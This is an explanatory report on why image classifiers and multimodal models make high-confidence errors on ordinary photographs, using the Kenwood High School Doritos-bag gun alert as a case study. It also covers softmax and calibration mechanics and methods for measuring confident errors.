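# Confident misclassification of ordinary photographs by image models: rare cases, tricky cases, and cases that are both

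## What a confident misclassification is, and the three kinds

An image classifier is a program that gives a photograph a label, such as "bagel" or "dog". It usually also gives a confidence, a number from 0 to 1 that should show how far to trust the label. A confident misclassification, or confident error, is a wrong label given with high confidence. Researchers also call it an "unknown unknown". This report covers confident errors on ordinary, unaltered photographs that most people would interpret easily. These errors matter because people who run classifiers tend to use low confidence as the signal to check a photograph themselves, so they can miss errors made with high confidence. One informal way to sort these errors is by whether the classifier has hardly seen the object before (a "rare" case), the view makes even a familiar object confusing (a "tricky" case), or both.

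A well-documented example comes from a school security camera in Maryland. On the evening of 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, then 16, was waiting with friends for a ride home outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County. He had been eating Doritos. The county's schools use Omnilert software to search footage from their existing cameras for guns, and it flagged Allen. Armed police came, handcuffed him, searched him and found only a crisp packet. In CNN's account, published by WTOP News as *Student handcuffed after Doritos bag mistaken for a gun* (2025), Allen describes his pose as "two hands and one finger out". The body-camera footage in CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system* shows officers searching him before they understood what the object was.

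The software rates how likely an object is to be a threat, and Omnilert's staff review alerts above a set threshold before the school gets them, as Matthews explains in *What is Omnilalert?* (2026). In this case the staff passed the alert on. According to the timeline from Baltimore County Public Schools (2025), the alert went out at 7:04 p.m., and three safety officials had reviewed and cancelled it by 7:06. At 7:17 the principal, who the district says did not know of the cancellation, reported the alert to the school's police officer. The first patrol officer arrived at 7:23. The armed response therefore resulted at least as much from the missed cancellation as from the wrong label.

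The statements from Omnilert that news organisations carried about the case include no confidence score. A year later, Allen and three friends sued the company, the county and the school board. They alleged in their complaint that the alert carried a 90 per cent confidence rating, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*. No court had ruled on the allegations when the outlet reported them in November 2026.

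### What goes into a classifier and what comes out

A digital photograph is a grid of numbers, typically three for each dot in the picture, which give the amounts of red, green and blue. A classifier runs those numbers through a long calculation and produces a score for each label it is able to give. Each of these labels is a class. The developers fix the list of classes beforehand, and this limits the answers: a classifier without a class for crisp packets cannot answer "crisp packet", however clear the picture. (Omnilert's program is strictly a detector, which must also find the object within the frame, but the step of deciding what the object is works in much the same way.)

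The calculation contains a great many numbers, which developers set by training the model. They collect photographs that people have labelled, called the training set, and adjust the numbers repeatedly until the model's answers mostly match the labels. They keep other labelled photographs aside as a test set. After training, they run the model on these photographs and count how often it is right.

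That count holds only for photographs like the ones in the test set, which can be easier to classify than those a model meets in use. *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* (Aroyo and Paritosh, 2021) complains that many test sets consist of pictures whose subject is easy to identify. Aroyo and Paritosh, then research scientists at Google, were announcing CATS4ML, a public contest to find photographs that models get confidently wrong. They use "weak spots" to mean kinds of example that a model handles badly and that the test set lacks. The technology site Android Police, which covered the contest while it was open, instead blames training images that are too tidy. Both complaints may be right, but a gap in the training set can cause errors, while a gap in the test set only keeps developers from noticing them.

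A classifier's confidence is the score it gives its chosen answer. For example, if a hypothetical classifier with three classes gives a photograph 0.95 for "doughnut", 0.04 for "bagel" and 0.01 for "muffin", its answer is "doughnut" and its confidence is 0.95. That score can be read as a 95 per cent chance that the picture shows a doughnut only if somebody has checked that answers at 0.95 are right about 95 times in 100.

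The Kenwood alert shows how far a model's confidence may be from its accuracy. Maryland's inspector general for education investigated the case and reported that the district had received thousands of Omnilert alerts since 2023, fewer than 1 per cent of which required a call to the police (The Baltimore Banner, November 2025). In WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*, a lawyer for the students said there were 12 false positives a day in the county. These figures do not measure the accuracy of a 90 per cent rating, because the alerts presumably carried many different scores, and the lawyer's count deserves some caution because it comes from one side of a lawsuit. Still, they give no reason to read "90 per cent" as nine real guns in every ten alerts.

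### Known unknowns and confident errors

Aroyo and Paritosh divide weak spots into two categories. A known unknown is a photograph on which the model is unsure of the right class. The research field of active learning studies a remedy, which is to have people label the examples on which the model is uncertain. In their illustration, a person decides whether a photograph shows a cat only when the model is unsure. They find it comforting that confidence goes along with performance, because people can then see where the model is likely to be wrong.

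A confident error breaks that link, so the same remedy can't be automated for it. Suppose a photo service sends every answer below 0.80 to a human checker. A bagel that the model labels "doughnut" at 0.60 goes to the checker, who corrects it. A bagel that the model labels "doughnut" at 0.95 skips the checker, as do all the real doughnuts at 0.95, and the service can't use confidence to tell them apart. Raising the threshold to 0.96 would catch this bagel, but it would also send the checker every correct answer between 0.80 and 0.96, and it would still miss a wrong answer at 0.98. If the service keeps raising the threshold, the checker eventually reviews everything and the classifier saves no work. To catch a confident error without checking everything, the service needs information other than the model's confidence.

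Omnilert does the opposite. Its staff review images that score above a threshold, so false alarms reach a person by design. The company defended itself in a statement to WMAR-2 News by saying that the system sends anything that could be a firearm to trained people, because missing a real gun is the worst outcome. But if the software scores a real gun below the threshold, no alert goes out and the staff have nothing to review.

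These mistakes are usually called false positives, when the model gives a label that does not apply, and false negatives, when it omits a label that does. One photograph can produce both. The contest's introductory slides, *CATS4ML* by Aroyo, Paritosh, Wong and colleagues, show a picture that human raters judged to be a bagel and not a doughnut. The model labeled it "doughnut", a false positive, and did not label it "bagel", a false negative.

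With a classifier that must choose a single class, these are two descriptions of one mistake, since choosing "doughnut" rules out "bagel". The contest treats each pairing of an image with a label as a separate yes-or-no question, and then the two errors can come apart. A model might answer yes to both labels and be wrong only about the doughnut. Separate questions also change what a confident error looks like. If a model gives "bagel" a score of 0.03, that low number is no sign of doubt: it amounts to a confident no, at 0.97. (The numbers are again invented; the slides give only yes and no.)

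The two mistakes feel quite different to someone using the labels. If a photo of a bagel is labelled as a doughnut, a person searching for doughnuts will see it and can easily ignore it, but a person searching for bagels won't see it and has no reason to suspect that it exists.

### Two tests for a photograph

The contest was for unmanipulated photographs that met two tests. People had to be able to interpret the photograph reliably, and many models had to confidently classify it differently.

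1. People read the photograph reliably. If they cannot agree on what it shows, there is no firm answer against which to mark the model wrong.
2. The model is wrong with high confidence. If its confidence is low, the photograph is a known unknown, and a person can be brought in to check it.

Researchers can also make a model confidently wrong by adding noise to a picture that is too faint for a person to notice. Aroyo and Paritosh treat these images separately because they show what a deliberate manipulator could do, whereas unaltered photographs better show how a model fails in daily use.

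The Kenwood image is hard to judge by the first test. Blake Mitchell, a spokesperson for Omnilert, told The Baltimore Banner that to most people it still looks like a gun, even when they know that it is not one. Allen, who was shown the image by police, told the same newspaper that it looked like a bag of chips. Omnilert declined to share the image, citing its privacy policy, so outsiders cannot check for themselves. If Allen is right and the 90 per cent figure is accurate, this is close to a textbook confident error, but if Mitchell is right, the picture is ambiguous and the software made a mistake that people make too.

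The reviewers' decisions give some evidence, but it is mixed. Omnilert's staff approved the alert, which favours Mitchell. But they saw the image after the software had already flagged it as a gun. In *Omnilert*, the students' lawyers, the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, warn that people tend to trust an automated alert even against the evidence. The lawyers represent one side of the case, but their point is fair, because a proper test of how people read a photograph would not tell them the machine's answer first. The district's officials rejected the alert within two minutes, which favours Allen. However, they also had a short video, and a few seconds of movement may have made clear what the still image did not.

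### Rare, tricky, and both

The division of confident errors into three kinds comes from a single sentence in Android Police, with a few examples in brackets. It is a reporter's summary, not a tested scientific classification. Android Police lists Google and the contest as its sources, but neither the text of Google's announcement nor the text of the contest's slides uses the words "rare" or "tricky" for these errors. The terms may have come from the organisers by some other route, or they may be the journalist's own.

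Android Police calls a case rare when the object is so obscure that the model may not have been trained on it, and tricky when the framing, angle or position might be confusing, although a person can tell the answer at once from context. Some cases are both. The cases differ in whether the object is familiar to the model and whether the view is clear, so they can be arranged in a two-by-two grid.

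| | Plain view | Confusing view |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar object** | No name in the scheme | Tricky: a doughnut and a bagel that look alike; a supposed dog up a tree |
| **Seldom-seen object** | Rare: an obscure breed of dog | Rare and tricky: a racing car at an odd angle, through the shimmer over a hot track |

The scheme covers three of the grid's four cells. The fourth is for familiar objects in plain view, where one would expect a model to do well. But the definition of a confident error allows for mistakes there too, and they could be easy to overlook if the scheme has no category for them.

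The examples don't fit the grid neatly, because whether a model's label for an obscure breed counts as an error depends on the list of classes. If the only class available is "dog", that label is correct however rare the breed is. The error occurs when the model has classes for particular breeds and confidently picks the wrong one.

The dog up a tree is odder still. Android Police says that a dog probably would not be up a tree, and that a person uses this context to get the answer right. That makes sense if the animal is something else, perhaps a cat, and the model has labelled it "dog". If it really is a dog, the same context would push a person towards the wrong answer. The example also depends on the surroundings and has little to do with camera angle, while doughnuts and bagels are confusing because they look alike, so "tricky" already covers several sources of confusion. The angle and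 the shimmer plainly make the racing car difficult to recognise, but it is not obvious that racing cars are rare in collections of photographs.

The crisp packet at Kenwood looks like a tricky case under both explanations reported in The Baltimore Banner. Mitchell blamed the lighting, the colouring of the bag and the way Allen held it. The inspector general concluded that the software had not reacted to the bag at all, and attributed the alert to the movement, position and angle of Allen's hand, which held an item that stuck out slightly beyond the fingers. Hands and crisp packets are both everyday things, and both explanations depend on how they appeared on camera. But "familiar" in the grid means familiar to the model, which depends on how many pictures of people holding snacks were in Omnilert's training set, and neither explanation addresses that. If there were hardly any, the same photograph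 belongs one row down, with the racing car.

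## How a model comes to be confident and wrong

A classifier turns a photograph into a label and a confidence in three steps. It computes features from the pixels, combines them into one raw score for each class, and converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, using a formula called softmax. Softmax never changes which class ranks first, so a wrong label comes from the earlier steps. The confidence is the largest of the softmax numbers. It depends only on how far the top score is above the others, so it can be high even when the top class is wrong.

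### From pixels to raw scores

A feature is a number that rises when some pattern appears in the picture, such as an edge, a texture or a ring. The network computes features in layers, each layer using the numbers from the one before. Many networks do this with rectified linear units (ReLUs), which multiply each input by a weight, add up the results, and pass on the total if it is positive and zero otherwise.

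From the last layer of features, the network computes a weighted sum for every class, which is the raw score of that class. Take an invented classifier with only three features, and a photograph of a shiny bagel whose seeds face away from the camera. The "ring" feature comes out at 2, "gloss" at 2 and "seeds" at 0. If the weights for "doughnut" are 1.5, 2 and −1, the doughnut score is 3 + 4 − 0 = 7. With weights of 1.5, 0 and 2 the bagel scores 3, and with weights of −1, 2 and 1 the muffin scores 2. Nothing has malfunctioned here. The gloss really is in the picture, and glossy rings in the training set were presumably almost all doughnuts. (Real networks have hundreds or thousands of features, and most of them have no neat name.)

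### What softmax keeps and what it discards

Softmax raises the number e, about 2.718, to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. For K classes with raw scores s₁ to s_K, the confidence in class k is:

p_k = e^(s_k) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + … + e^(s_K))

For the bagel photograph, e³ is 20.1, e⁷ is 1,096.6 and e² is 7.4. They add up to 1,124.1. Dividing 1,096.6 by 1,124.1 gives 0.976, so the model labels the bagel "doughnut" with 97.6 per cent confidence.

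Now suppose that a photograph of a rubber ring gets a score 5 points lower for every class.

| Class | Bagel photograph: score | Confidence | Rubber ring: score | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bagel | 3 | 1.8% | −2 | 1.8% |
| Doughnut | 7 | 97.6% | 2 | 97.6% |
| Muffin | 2 | 0.7% | −3 | 0.7% |

The confidences are identical because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by e⁷ gives the doughnut's confidence as 1 / (1 + e⁻⁴ + e⁻⁵), which contains only its leads of 4 and 5 points. Softmax discards the overall level of the scores, so if the rubber ring's low scores mean that it matches all three foods badly, that information is lost.

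### A list without "none of these"

The confidences must add up to 1 whatever the photograph shows. Given a picture of a bicycle, the three-class model must still divide all its confidence among bagel, doughnut and muffin. *Improving Deep Network Robustness to Unknown Inputs with Objectosphere* states that softmax "by construction cannot return none of the known classes".

In *What Image Classifiers Can Do About Unknown Objects*, the engineer Pete Warden (2018) describes an app for diagnosing plant diseases that worked well on leaves but classified a computer keyboard as a damaged crop. At Warden's earlier company, people pointed a demonstration phone at their own faces, and it labeled them "oxygen mask" or "seat belt". Its 1,000 classes included no label for people, but most of the training photographs of masks and seat belts had faces in them. It labeled a plate "toilet seat", the nearest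 white circular object on its list.

A forced choice explains why the model gives a wrong label, but not why it gives one confidently. Softmax would allow the three-class model to assign each class a probability of one third. For high confidence, the top score must also be well above the others.

Warden doubts that adding an "unknown" class is a simple fix, because somebody has to choose examples for it from an almost limitless range of pictures. If an unlisted dog breed looks nearly identical to a listed one, putting it in "unknown" is likely to make the model label many photographs of the listed breed "unknown" too. The Objectosphere paper finds that a background class, or a threshold on softmax confidence, helps but is generally not enough for classes absent from training. A model that makes a separate yes-or-no prediction for every class, as in the CATS4ML contest, avoids the forced choice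 because it can predict no for all of them.

Warden gives another reason not to read the outputs as probabilities, which is that they reflect the proportions of the training set. If penguins are common in that set, the classifier will report some penguins in the Amazon jungle, and presumably all of those reports will be wrong.

### Why training widens the gaps

Developers usually train classifiers to minimise cross-entropy loss. For a single photograph, this is the negative natural logarithm of the confidence that the model gives to the correct class:

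loss = −ln(p_correct)

Suppose the model had given the scores 3, 7 and 2 to a photograph of a real doughnut. The loss would be 0.025. If training then doubled the scores to 6, 14 and 4, the label would stay the same, but the confidence would rise from 97.6 to 99.96 per cent and the loss would fall to 0.0004. The loss reaches zero only at a confidence of exactly 100 per cent, which would require an infinite gap between the scores. Widening the gap therefore always lowers the loss a little further on a photograph that the model already gets right.

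Cross-entropy penalises confident errors. If a photograph labelled "bagel" gets the same scores, the loss is 4.0, and doubling the scores raises it to 8.0. But training computes this loss only on photographs in the training set. Once the model labels nearly all of those correctly, widening the gaps between its scores lowers the loss on almost all of them. A new photograph that activates the same features then gets the same wide gaps, whether or not the predicted label is right.

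### Confidence far from the training data

In networks of ReLU units, the gaps can grow even wider on inputs unlike anything in the training set. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that, for almost any input x, the network's confidence on α times x approaches 100 per cent as the factor α grows without limit.

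The proof relies on the fact that a ReLU unit outputs its total when that total is positive and zero otherwise. A network of these units therefore divides the input space into a finite number of convex regions, and within each region every raw score is a straight-line function of the input. Multiplying x by a growing factor α moves it outward along a ray. Because the regions are convex and finite in number, the ray must eventually enter one and stay there. From then on each score changes at a constant rate, so the class with the highest rate gains an ever-larger lead. If the rates were 1 for bagel, 3 for doughnut and 0.5 for muffin, and nothing else contributed to the scores, the confidence in "doughnut" would be 82 per cent at α = 1 and 99.7 per cent at α = 3.

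The theorem covers networks with ReLU or "leaky" ReLU units and the usual kinds of layer, provided that no two classes have identical weights on the input within a region. Hein and colleagues consider this a very weak condition for any normally trained network. Dividing all the scores by a constant does not help, since the gaps between them still grow without limit. Hein and colleagues also show that radial basis function networks, which score an input by its distance from stored examples, avoid the problem by giving nearly equal confidence to every class far from the training data. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that adding a suitably designed extra class also prevents this extreme confidence.

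Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem has a serious limit for photographs. Pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, so a photograph multiplied by 1,000 is no longer a photograph. They also measured what networks do on pictures within the permitted range. One network was trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes of animals and vehicles. Its average confidence was 0.95 on the CIFAR-10 test set and 0.76 on photographs from ImageNet, a much larger collection, after they had removed the classes similar to CIFAR-10's. So confidence fell on unfamiliar photographs, contrary to a naive reading of the theorem, but not far enough to be a useful warning. A confidence threshold low enough to accept 95 per cent of the CIFAR-10 photographs would also have accepted 70 per cent of the ImageNet ones.

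Hein and colleagues' attempted fix gives more reason to doubt that distance from the training images is the main problem with photographs. They retrained the network to give low confidence on random noise. Its average confidence on noise fell from 0.83 to 0.10, the lowest possible with ten classes, but on ImageNet photographs it fell only from 0.76 to 0.74. The same retraining worked much better on a network trained to read house numbers, whose average confidence on ImageNet photographs fell from 0.73 to 0.37. Hein and colleagues observe that confidence is harder to reduce when the new images are similar in structure to the training images. Most photographs that confuse a photograph classifier will have this similarity.

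### Missing features and new ones

*The Familiarity Hypothesis* (Dietterich and Guyer, 2022) gives a better account of ordinary photographs. It examines methods that flag an object as belonging to a new class when the highest raw score is low. Dietterich and Guyer hypothesize that these methods succeed mainly because familiar features are absent, not because the network detects anything new. A network learns features that help to separate its training classes, so it has no features for what is distinctive about an object from outside those classes. The only sign of novelty is that the usual features respond less.

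Dietterich and Guyer found that, in a network trained on six of the CIFAR-10 classes, photographs from those classes activated about ten features above a chosen level, while photographs from the other four activated about six. To check whether the missing features belonged to the objects or the backgrounds, they trained another network on eight kinds of object, including dogs, trains and potted plants. They blurred the object in each photograph and recorded which features changed. Then they ran the network on seven new kinds, such as cats and sofas. Almost all the variation in how novel these objects appeared came from features that normally add to a class's score when its object is present.

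In the same experiment, the new objects at one extreme hardly activated those features, and their low top scores identified them as new. Those at the other extreme activated the features more strongly than an average member of the class the network assigned them to, which shows how a confident error can arise. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) describes a related problem, the "familiarity trap", in which models tend to confuse new categories with known ones that closely resemble them, and do so with high confidence.

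The hypothesis also has to explain why confidence stays high when familiar features really are missing. This happens partly because softmax confidence changes little while one class is far ahead. Suppose the top class for a typical known object outscores its two rivals by 8 and 10 points, which gives a confidence of 99.96 per cent. If a new object activates 60 per cent as many features and the gaps shrink in proportion, to 4.8 and 6 points, the confidence is still 98.9 per cent. The change is easy to detect in the raw scores, but it lowers confidence by only about one percentage point.

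Using the raw scores directly therefore helps only a little. Dietterich and Guyer compared the highest raw score with the highest softmax confidence for telling known objects from new ones. On five data sets, the raw score correctly ranked a random pair of one known and one new object more often, by 0.5 to 3.3 percentage points. The gain may be small partly because training gives the overall level of the scores no fixed meaning. Adding 5 to every score leaves the loss unchanged, so the loss does not train the network to lower all its scores for a rubber ring.

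Dietterich and Guyer tested two more predictions. If a network detects new objects only by the absence of familiar features, hiding a familiar object should make it look new. When they blurred the known objects, the share of pairs in which the network could tell known from new fell from 67 per cent to 54, close to the 50 per cent expected by chance. If better features improve detection, training on extra classes should help. Adding 80 CIFAR-100 classes to the 10 known ones in training raised the share from 76 to 89 per cent.

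They also point out that the method fails when a photograph contains a familiar object beside a new one. The familiar object activates its features as usual, so the top score is high and the new object goes undetected.

### Image-text models and the labels on offer

An image-text model such as CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, does not have a fixed list of classes. Users write the labels themselves. One part of the model turns the photograph into a long list of numbers, another part does the same for each label, and the model measures how similar the lists are. It then divides the similarities by a small number called the temperature, T, and applies softmax:

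p_k = e^(similarity_k / T) / (e^(similarity₁ / T) + … + e^(similarity_K / T))

The similarities for rival labels are often close together, and dividing them by a small temperature spreads them out. Our bagel might get 0.24 for "bagel", 0.27 for "doughnut" and 0.20 for "muffin" (invented figures again). At a temperature of 0.01, about what CLIP uses, "doughnut" leads by 3 and 7 instead of 0.03 and 0.07, and it gets a probability of 95 per cent. At a temperature of 0.05, the labels rank in the same order, but "doughnut" gets only 56 per cent.

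The choice of labels matters just as much. If the user leaves out "bagel", the confidence in "doughnut" rises to 99.9 per cent, although the model has no new evidence for it. If the user instead adds "shiny bagel" and it gets a similarity of 0.28, that label wins with 72 per cent and "doughnut" drops to 27 per cent. Being able to add labels can therefore correct an error that a fixed list would make unavoidable, but only if somebody thinks of the right label. Adding "something else" does not reliably help, because the model compares the photograph with those words just as it does with any other label.

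### Three kinds of confidence in multimodal models

A multimodal model answers in free text, which it produces one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of a word). There are at least three ways to get a confidence out of it:

- the probability that the model assigned to the tokens of its answer
- a figure that the model states in words when asked, such as "90 per cent"
- the share of repeated attempts at the same question that end in the same answer

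*Instinct vs. Reflection* (Dang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares token probability with stated confidence in seven models on six sets of multiple-choice questions about images. It reports that the two often differ. A model may state high confidence in an option whose token it gave a low probability.

Confidence based on token probabilities also depends on the forced choice. Dang and colleagues rescale the model's probabilities for the option letters to add up to 1, which amounts to a softmax over the options offered. If a question has two options and the model gives 2 per cent to "A", 0.05 per cent to "B", and the rest to tokens that are not options, rescaling gives "A" a confidence of 97.6 per cent.

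When Dang and colleagues ask a model to state its confidence in each option, the figures need not add up to 1, so the model can mark every option as unlikely. However, the model generates these figures as text, and no formula connects them to the scores behind the answer. Confidence can also be measured by how often repeated answers agree. This needs no access to the model's internals, but it requires running the model several times and cannot reveal a mistake the model makes every time, such as calling the bagel a doughnut in ten answers out of ten.

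Dang and colleagues fit a small formula that combines the token probability, the model's stated confidence and how closely the two match. They require that a rise in any of these never lowers the result. The combined number has a lower calibration error (roughly, the average gap between confidence and accuracy) than either the token probability or the stated confidence alone. Fitting the formula requires questions with known answers, and the result depends on future questions being similar to them.

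### Training a model to state its confidence

Other researchers try to make a model's stated confidence more accurate during training. Developers now often train multimodal models by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a question several times and training strengthens the attempts that earn a reward. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, a wrong answer stated with 99 per cent confidence earns the same reward as one stated with 50 per cent. *Ranking-Aware Calibration for Reliable Multimodal Reinforcement Learning* (Cui, Yang and Zhu, 2026) describes this as a structural reason for confident errors in these models.

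One answer is to make the reward depend on the confidence. Xiao, Xu and Gan (2026), in *VL-Calibration*, start from an existing reward of this kind, where c is the stated confidence and a is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

reward = a − (c − a)²

A wrong answer stated with 0.9 confidence gets a reward of −0.81, while one stated with 0.5 confidence gets −0.25. Always stating low confidence would reduce the reward for right answers, which is 0.99 at 0.9 confidence but only 0.75 at 0.5. If the model has a 60 per cent chance of being right, its expected reward is highest when it states a confidence of 0.6.

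Xiao and colleagues object that a single confidence score doesn't distinguish misreading a picture from reasoning badly about it. They train the model to describe the picture and give a visual confidence, then to reason and give a reasoning confidence. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the two, which is closer to the lower one than a plain average would be. For example, 0.3 and 0.9 combine to 0.45 rather than 0.6. Since nobody has labelled which descriptions are correct, they estimate visual certainty by hiding most of the image and measuring how much the model's probabilities for the description's words change. A large change suggests that the description depends on the picture, and the estimate is highest when the model also had little uncertainty about each word.

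Over thirteen sets of questions, this training reduced the average calibration error from 0.421 to 0.098 in a version of the Qwen3-VL model with 4 billion weights, and from 0.401 to 0.071 in one with 8 billion. The best competing training method reached 0.167 on the smaller model and 0.171 on the larger. Most of the sets consist of mathematics, diagrams and logic puzzles. On A-OKVQA, which consists of questions about everyday photographs, the smaller model's error fell from 0.022 to 0.017, while the larger model's rose from 0.057 to 0.059. The average improvement is therefore weak evidence of the training's effect on ordinary photographs, where these models had much less room to improve.

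Cui and colleagues use comparisons instead of a target figure. The model answers the same question several times, and their method penalises it unless its right answers have clearly higher confidence than its wrong ones. The method also penalises the model if its confidence doesn't drop when they degrade the image. The gains are modest. On clean images, the calibration error of a 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5-VL model fell from 0.323 to 0.270. In their example, the question was about the age of a train station. Before the training, the model answered wrongly with a confidence of 90. Afterwards it correctly answered "an old station" with a confidence of 70. But in its reasoning for the second answer, the model wrote that the station is probably not very old, so it is hard to credit either the right answer or the lower confidence to better reasoning.

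A calibrated confidence score can also trigger further processing. In *SAVOR* (2026), low confidence makes the model crop and enlarge part of the image before it answers or declines to answer. This can help when the model is unsure, but not when it is confident and wrong.

### Whether stated confidence depends on the answer

A model could achieve a low calibration error without assessing its own answers. If it is right on 80 per cent of questions of a certain type, it can state 80 per cent confidence for all of them and be perfectly calibrated, but that figure would not help find the 20 per cent it gets wrong. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* that something like this happens in practice. They studied the 4-billion-weight Qwen3-VL model before and after VL-Calibration training, on four sets of mathematical questions with images.

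They first replaced one part of what the model had written (its description of the image, its reasoning or its answer) and left the rest as it was. Then they compared the probabilities the model gave to each possible confidence from 0 to 10. The table gives the share of comparisons in which these probabilities hardly changed.

| Part replaced | Before calibration training | After calibration training |
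|---|---|---|
| Description of the image | about 40% | 82–90% |
| Reasoning | 18–23% | 34–48% |
| Answer | 58–72% | 78–89% |

The answer row is the most damaging, because a confidence that stays the same when the answer changes can hardly be about the answer. The description row is less damaging, because the model still had the image and may have relied on it. The rise after training should also be read cautiously. The trained model gives two confidence scores, and Yang and colleagues averaged the changes in both. Its visual confidence need not change when only the reasoning does, so the averaging could make the trained model's confidence seem less responsive than it is.

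Their other tests support the same conclusion. As they blocked the model's access to more of its own text, its confidence fell slightly until 75 per cent was blocked, then rose again when all of it was blocked. They also measured confidence just before phrases such as "wait" and "let me recheck", and again after the sentence that followed. In the untrained model, confidence changed by no more than 0.02 in 78.5 per cent of cases. The figure for the trained model was 49 per cent, so its confidence changed more often, but confidence did not tend to fall in either model.

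Equal confidence in two wrong answers would not be a fault, so Yang and colleagues also built pairs with one correct version and one containing a single flaw. They measured how much more confidence the model gave the correct version. For the 8-billion-weight model, this margin shrank after VL-Calibration training, even though the calibration error was low. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) used deliberately altered images and likewise found that confidence can change while the answer stays the same.

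The case against relying on a model's stated confidence is strongest for small models solving mathematical problems, because they write a long chain of reasoning that their stated confidence can fail to reflect. Naming the object in a photograph takes far less reasoning, and the model may be able to judge from the image alone how likely it is to be right. If so, its confidence would reflect how difficult the photograph looks, and it would still report high confidence for a bagel that looks like an easily recognised doughnut.

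## How confident errors are measured

To measure confident errors, researchers need photographs with known labels, a model's answer and confidence for each one, and a threshold above which they count an answer as confident. For example, a hypothetical classifier might label 1,000 photographs, with the threshold set at 0.90.

| Confidence | Photographs | Wrong answers | Accuracy | Mean confidence |
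|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 or more | 800 | 40 | 95% | 0.97 |
| Below 0.90 | 200 | 80 | 60% | 0.62 |

The classifier labels 880 of the 1,000 photographs correctly, so its overall accuracy is 88 per cent. All 120 errors lower that figure equally, including the 40 made with high confidence.

### Counting errors above a threshold

Two simple fractions separate the confident errors from the rest:

error rate above the threshold = confident wrong answers / all confident answers = 40 / 800 = 5%

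confident share of errors = confident wrong answers / all wrong answers = 40 / 120 = 33%

The first fraction is the risk that a confident answer is wrong. The second is the share of errors that a person would miss by checking only the low-confidence answers.

The error rate above the threshold can be low just because few photographs reach the threshold. If only ten out of 1,000 do and the model is right about all ten, the rate is zero, but a person has to check the other 990. Researchers therefore report the error rate together with coverage, the share of photographs for which the model's answer is accepted. Coverage is 1 per cent in this case, compared with 80 per cent in the earlier example.

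The confident share of errors can rise even when a classifier improves. If the developers fix 40 of the 80 low-confidence errors and change nothing else, the share rises from 33 to 50 per cent, although the number of confident errors stays at 40.

In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) call the error rate among predictions above a confidence threshold "selective risk". They propose dividing the same 40 errors by all 1,000 photographs, which gives a "generalized risk" of 4 per cent. This is the chance that a photograph entering the system ends in a silent failure, meaning a wrong answer that nobody checks.

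None of these fractions shows whether the errors are concentrated in one kind of photograph. All 40 confident errors could be among 50 confidently labelled photographs of shiny bagels, for example. The classifier would then be wrong on 80 per cent of those photographs and on none of the other 750 confident answers, but the error rate above the threshold would still be 5 per cent.

### Expected calibration error

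Expected calibration error is the most common summary of how well confidence matches accuracy. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, compute it by sorting answers into M bins according to their confidence. For each bin B_m, containing |B_m| of the n answers, they take the gap between accuracy and mean confidence, and then they average the gaps, giving larger bins more weight:

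ECE = Σ (|B_m| / n) × |accuracy(B_m) − mean confidence(B_m)|

Researchers often use 10 or 15 bins, but two are enough for the example:

ECE = 0.8 × |0.95 − 0.97| + 0.2 × |0.60 − 0.62| = 0.02

The classifier is well calibrated, and a third of its errors are confident. Both can be true because calibration does not require every confident answer to be right. A perfectly calibrated model with a mean confidence of 0.95 on 800 photographs should get 40 of them wrong.

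Recalibration therefore can't remove these errors. The usual method, temperature scaling, divides all the raw scores by one constant, which developers choose using labelled photographs. If this lowered the mean confidences to 0.95 and 0.60, the calibration error would fall to zero, but every label would stay the same, including the 120 wrong ones. *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors* (2020) applies temperature scaling before searching for confident errors, so that poor calibration alone cannot explain the errors it finds.

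Averaging within a bin also hides the errors on the shiny bagels. If their mean confidence is 0.97, like that of the other photographs in the bin, their gap is 0.77, because only 20 per cent of the answers are right. The other 750 photographs have a gap of 0.03 in the opposite direction, so the gap for the whole bin is only 0.02. *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?* (2026) warns of this masking and therefore reports a second measure alongside calibration error. Guo and colleagues also describe maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin, but it doesn't reveal the problem here because the bagels share a bin with the other photographs.

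*Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a model can have zero calibration error if it always reports its overall accuracy as its confidence. Here, the model would report a confidence of 0.88 for every photograph.

Calibration error may also fall as accuracy gets worse. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three newer image classifiers with three older ones. The newer models were underconfident on ordinary ImageNet photographs, unlike a network Guo and colleagues tested in 2017, whose confidence was well above its accuracy. One newer model, ConvNeXt, had an accuracy of 86.2 per cent and a calibration error of 0.094, while an older vision transformer had an accuracy of 81.8 per cent and an error of 0.038.

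When Hekler and colleagues tested the newer models on increasingly corrupted pictures, both accuracy and calibration error fell. The models' confidence had been too low for their accuracy, and the gap narrowed because accuracy dropped faster than confidence. For example, a hypothetical model with 88 per cent accuracy and a mean confidence of 0.80 has a gap of 0.08. If harder photographs reduce its accuracy to 76 per cent and its mean confidence to 0.74, the gap shrinks to 0.02 even though the number of errors doubles.

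Recalibrating a model on easy photographs can make its calibration worse on corrupted ones. In their results, temperature scaling reduced ConvNeXt's calibration error on ordinary ImageNet from 0.094 to 0.016. But for EVA, another newer model, it raised the error on the two most severe levels of corruption by 0.018 and 0.034.

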